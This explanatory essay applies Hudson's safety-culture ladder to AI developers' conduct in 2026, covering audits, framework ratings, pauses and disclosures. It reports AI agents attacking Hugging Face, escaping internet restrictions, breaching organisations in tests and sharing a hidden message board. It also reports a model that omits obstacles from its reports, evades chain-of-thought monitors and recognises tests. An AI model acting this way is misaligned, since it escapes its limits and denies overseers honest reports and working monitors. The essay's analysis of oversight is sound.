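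**The reviewer can rate the maturity of the processes.** The reviewer groups the commitments into processes, such as outside testing, and judges whether each one has reached a target level. A low level might mean that staff arrange testing in a hurry before each release, and a higher one that they plan it early and use what they learn to improve the next round. This could reveal that a company keeps its promises only through last-minute effort, but it also brings back the measurement problems of the safety ladders.

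Homewood and colleagues propose minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of the review. The minimalist version grades the framework directly and the other two use controls, so none relies on maturity ratings. Avoiding such ratings seems sensible when a fine or a company's reputation depends on the result, because the company can dispute a missing test report more fairly than a low rating. Maturity ratings, like ladder scores, may be more useful for discussion inside the company.

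The evidence a review uses matters as much as its method. A minimalist review would use only "structural" sources, such as published policies and organisation charts, and would do little more than confirm that formal arrangements exist. A comprehensive one would add internal reports, staff interviews and technical records, such as those from monitoring systems. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers, but they also warn that staff may censor themselves.

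More access also creates risks, since a reviewer who sees security systems could leak their weaknesses. One study found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Restrictions on copying and note-taking reduce this risk but make it harder for an auditor to compare managers' statements with the records.

The Illinois bill requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which suggests the second of the three methods, though it doesn't specify one. It also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices. But in 2025 Homewood and colleagues could find no practical guidance for reviews of this kind, so the first auditors will probably have to work out much of the method themselves.

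## What AI developers' conduct shows so far

In December 2026 the first Illinois audits were still more than a year away, and the European Commission had been able to enforce its rules for only four months. The best evidence on AI developers is therefore how they responded during 2026 when models under test got into other organisations' computer systems. Hudson's table can help sort their responses, but he wrote it for oil and gas companies, and some of it fits AI developers poorly.

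### Where the ladder fits badly

Shell's hazard analysis started from a register of hazards, most of which people knew from experience. An AI developer also has to plan for abilities that no model has had yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated the frameworks of twelve developers and found that none committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10% on that criterion. So none of them could truthfully repeat the calculative slogan about having systems in place for all hazards. Testing is also less reliable for AI models than for industrial equipment, because a model may hide an ability, or behave better, when it recognises a test.

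Hudson's reactive stage depends on a company being able to have an accident, learn from it and carry on. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers may not be able to learn this way, because some of the possible harms, such as biological weapons made with a model's help, could be global or irreversible. The lack of accidents also leaves managers at the calculative stage with little data for estimating risk. Engineers can estimate that a pump seal fails once in 50 years because they have records of other seals failing, but there is no comparable record of models escaping their developers' control.

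The people at risk also differ. A fitter who shouts about an open valve may be saving her own life. An AI researcher who finds a dangerous flaw is usually no more exposed to it than anyone else, and if she owns shares in the company, she may lose money by reporting it. This is a difference of degree, since most of the victims at Bhopal lived outside the plant, and safety culture still matters in chemical plants.

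Finally, safety efforts at some AI developers departed from the order Hudson described. He thought that legislation usually gives companies their first push, but METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and the first developer tried one that September, more than two years before SB 53 took effect. Twelve companies published frameworks after pledging to do so around a 2024 summit in Seoul, though Stelling and colleagues name six others that had made the pledge and not kept it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he helped found the company. Concern about safety may therefore have come before safety systems at some developers, whereas Hudson thought that belief usually lags behind new procedures. Such a company could have proactive attitudes but reactive systems, so no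 single rung of the ladder would describe it.

Nobody seems to have published a proper ladder assessment of an AI developer. The closest is a wiki page by EA Crux Project, which lists Hudson's five levels and, in a separate table, estimates how many safety staff four companies have. It describes Anthropic's culture as "strong by design" and OpenAI's as "under pressure", but doesn't assign either company a level. The staff estimates look old, because they give Anthropic 50 to 100 or more safety staff, and in November 2026 the company was moving more than 100 people into such work at once. The size of a safety department wouldn't establish a company's level anyway, because Hudson expected generative companies to have small ones.

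### Ratings of the companies

The study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed rating of what developers have promised. It uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion its framework doesn't mention and 100% on one it treats in an exemplary way. Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company whose framework matched the best existing one on each criterion would have scored 54%.

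These scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious. The researchers work for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, and they disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write the framework that came third.

The method scores only what a company's framework describes, and this limit is clearest on risk culture, where eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less and the chip-maker NVIDIA scored 75%. NVIDIA's framework mentions "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its engineers, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs and holding regular safety drills. A company that did all this would look fairly proactive, but nobody checked whether a drill had taken place. xAI scored 50%, partly because its framework raises the possibility of surveying employees. A company whose engineers argued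 frankly about risk every week could have scored zero if its framework didn't mention it.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing results.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. These go beyond documents to include test results, incidents and how companies had treated whistleblowers. The table compares the two ratings for the five companies that appear in both.

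| | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Index score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 |

Meta and Google DeepMind swap places in the Index, probably because it assesses more than companies' promises. Its reviewers also found a gap between policy and conduct at several companies. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but Meta had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

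The Index still depends on what companies disclose, and only five of the nine answered its survey. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its approach "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The Index covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before most of the year's pauses and disclosures. The French company Mistral came last despite Europe's strict law, but this is weak evidence of the law's effect because the Commission couldn't enforce it until two months after that cutoff.

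As the American and European legal deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks. All except xAI also weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally if a model came too close to a danger threshold.

### Stopping before anyone gets hurt

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

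SB 53 allowed this, since it doesn't require developers to state in their frameworks when they will halt development. It is less clear whether SB 53 also caused it. The law had taken effect eight weeks earlier, and its fines give companies a reason to promise less. But Anthropic had already written a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53. If the attorney general can enforce only that document, Anthropic gained little legal protection by weakening the other one, and competition is the likelier explanation. Developers were already measuring their risks against their competitors' in 2025, before the fines existed.

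Stelling and colleagues rated the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was the more comprehensive of Anthropic's two documents. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes the pair as evidence that Anthropic will write one submission for the law and another "for real". That may be a sensible way to keep an ambitious policy out of court, but it would also mean that the law applies to the less comprehensive document.

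The argument for a conditional pause is that a careful company that stops alone loses the lead, and its influence over how the industry behaves, to less careful ones. The argument against it is that if every developer waits for the others, none of them ever has to stop. Standards can also drift. If each developer allowed itself a model up to 10% riskier than its rival's latest, the risk after ten releases could be about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) what it was at the start, without any company breaking its own rule.

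A joint pause would avoid this, but competition law may hinder it. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises developers on how to reduce the legal risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work several times in 2026, whatever they had promised in their frameworks. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's first pauses, which the company had described in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Axios covered OpenAI's first pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the Press Trust of India covered its second in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the model that OpenAI shelved. The source for the most recent case, Anthropic's delay in November, is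 a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

| | What the company held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models, for two weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training exercises, for several weeks | Its own incidents |
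| OpenAI, September | Training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's escape from internet restrictions |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests |
| Anthropic, November | Start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

The first three pauses are reactive in Hudson's sense, because they followed something going wrong. The Associated Press tied OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents, so it still counts as reactive. But the pauses had practical value. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off its models' internet access, which reduces the danger whether or not anyone's attitude has changed.

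Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an organisation that works on AI standards, told Fortune the slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing", and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks more proactive. The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what kind of work it had done. By Hudson's later test, the internal tests were effective, because their results changed a decision that would have brought in money. However, the decision followed a summer of incidents, when another would have been especially embarrassing, so this one case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have done the same in a quiet year.

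OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In its published safety assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This is close to one of the faults that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still be better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, since OpenAI compared it with the older GPT-6. But the episode shows why it matters who sets the standard, because a company can hold back one model and then accept a similar weakness in the next.

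Anthropic's November delay fits the proactive stage best. The company moved the start of training from November to January to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developer intends. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety work. Amodei said no security incident caused the delay, though Anthropic had had several that year. According to Bloomberg, the company was also about to go public that month. That gave it a reason to look careful, but a company seeking investors would also prefer not to announce delays.

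None of the three state laws specifies when a developer must stop training, so they would have required these decisions only if a company's own framework did. The EU Code, which both companies have signed, is stricter about continuing development when the risk is unacceptable, and it might have required some of the pauses. But the reasons the companies gave in public were about their models and safeguards.

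Amodei now proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days between finishing an advanced model and using it in research on later models, much longer than the 14-day wait his own company, Anthropic, plans to try. The difference follows from the argument about rivals, since a company that waits three months falls behind unless its competitors have to wait too. On this view, a mandate could let a developer do what it already believes is right. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that critics, including a congressman who wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, think the proposal would still fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

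### What happens to bad news

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The incident-reporting duties in the AI laws didn't require Anthropic to tell the public, since those reports go to officials. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may have required it to warn affected organisations. So Anthropic seems to have gone beyond the AI laws, as a proactive company would.

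But the first of the tests took place in April, and Anthropic announced the breaches two weeks after Hugging Face had announced its own. Some of the delay must have been spent noticing the problem, investigating it or deciding what to say. Silence had also become riskier once reporters were asking which other developers had similar problems. This doesn't make the disclosure insincere, but a calculative company might have made the same disclosure after comparing the risks of speaking with the risks of being found out.

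In the GPT-6.2 assessment, OpenAI reported that its new models had become easier to talk out of their safeguards in some respects, and that it had adjusted them in response. It also reported that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Thezvi praises OpenAI for reporting problems plainly but sees no plan to fix this one.

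SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new model, but OpenAI could probably have complied with much less detail than it gave in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which even has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Westrum's standard also requires somebody to act on bad news once it is published. OpenAI acted on the weakened safeguards, but released a model that its monitors could sometimes miss.

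How a company handles bad news from employees is harder to judge from outside. Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. The policies' useful provisions included anonymous channels and coverage of reports about broken safety frameworks, but even the best policy scored at or near zero on how the company would investigate a report. Some reviewers noted that no retaliation had come to light at several of the lowest-graded companies. That could mean employees there are content, or that they don't dare to complain.

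### Whether anybody checks the valve

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that models in training had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board. According to thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, this had gone on for months. The company had meant to keep the models apart, but apparently nobody had tested whether the separation worked. This is the same failure as auditing the signatures on fifty work permits without inspecting any valves, and it belongs to the calculative stage in Hudson's table.

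After the event, OpenAI did let an outside organization, METR, investigate how the agents had behaved. METR published its own report in August, alongside OpenAI's.

Regular checks are rare. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues rated scored zero for internal audits of AI risk. Anthropic's old policy promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The Index also criticises the timing of OpenAI's outside tests. OpenAI had said that these finished only after its own staff had used the model widely, by which time a dangerous model could already have done harm inside the company.

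In September Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees. OpenAI said it would do the same. This may be the year's most important change for the marker on checking, because someone who can read internal messages and question engineers may learn that a procedure is written down but not followed. No AI law required embedded evaluators, though the voluntary White House accord encouraged something similar.

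By late November Anthropic had evaluators at work. Thezvi's *AI #197*, an early December post, describes OpenAI as allowing "at least some form of" embedded evaluator. Thezvi argues that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because real openness would expose trade secrets and cause a lot of inconvenience. The companies have a fair reason for some limits, since an evaluator who knows how a model works could leak that information. But the scheme's value depends on those limits, because an evaluator who sees only policies and organisation charts can't find a message board that the managers don't know about.

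InfoCom reports that Anthropic has also begun to assess risks when it trains models and uses them internally. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, so the law may have contributed to this change, though the company might have made it anyway.

### Doubting a good result

Generative companies don't relax after a long run without accidents. Similarly, a generative AI developer would doubt a good test result, and AI developers have a particular reason to do so.

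Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of tasks when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 75% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is:

25% × 4% = 1%

Its successor is just as badly behaved but recognises 90% of tests:

10% × 4% = 0.4%

A manager would see misbehaviour fall by more than half, although users would be no safer. BP's managers made a similar mistake when they took falling injury rates as a sign that the refinery was safe from explosions.

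OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that the two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. Thezvi concludes that similar scores from a more test-aware model suggest that things are getting worse. That is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how differently the model behaves when it thinks it is unobserved, which is hard to measure.

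OpenAI deserves credit for publishing facts that cast doubt on its own results. A company that only wanted good numbers would have left them out, and it isn't obvious that any law required OpenAI to include them. But a proactive company would also let the doubt affect what it did next. OpenAI says it increased its monitoring and released the model. A firmer response would require someone with the power to block a release, and the Index's reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its internal safety advisory group.

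Outsiders could also question good results, but the frameworks give them little protection. All twelve frameworks scored zero on promising to let outside testers write their reports without interference. The Index's reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

### What employees can change

In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter about "pacing the frontier", calling on developers to prepare to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic said in its August post that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed. On 12 September, Amodei published the first of his essays on the subject and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and matched that commitment.

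This could be an example of the workforce changing what managers do, which Hudson associated with the proactive stage, and the order of events fits. But leaders who sign a letter alongside their staff may already agree with it, and they may have used this one to announce a policy they were already planning. The letter was also mainly a request for coordination, which requires nothing of a company until its rivals accept. The embedded evaluators and the November delay, by contrast, burdened Anthropic immediately.

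The signatories wanted the whole industry to slow down, so they had to address people outside their own companies. Staff at a proactive company could use an ordinary meeting to raise a problem the company can fix by itself, such as a flawed permit form. Employees' willingness to sign in public suggests that at least some of them didn't expect punishment.

No law required the letter or obliged managers to answer it. SB 53's special protections cover certain staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and a general call to slow down might not count as either.

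AI researchers also have a kind of influence that most miners lack, because rival companies compete to hire them. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, and thezvi points out that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job. If Amodei is even partly right, employees can push a developer up the ladder by leaving or refusing to join. Researchers who are in short supply would have the most influence of this kind, and the contractors and junior staff who may be the first to notice that something is wrong would have much less.

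A clearer sign of workforce influence would be employees stopping a release that their managers wanted. The test results that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra must have come from people at the company, but public accounts don't show whether those people had to argue for the decision or managers reached it first.
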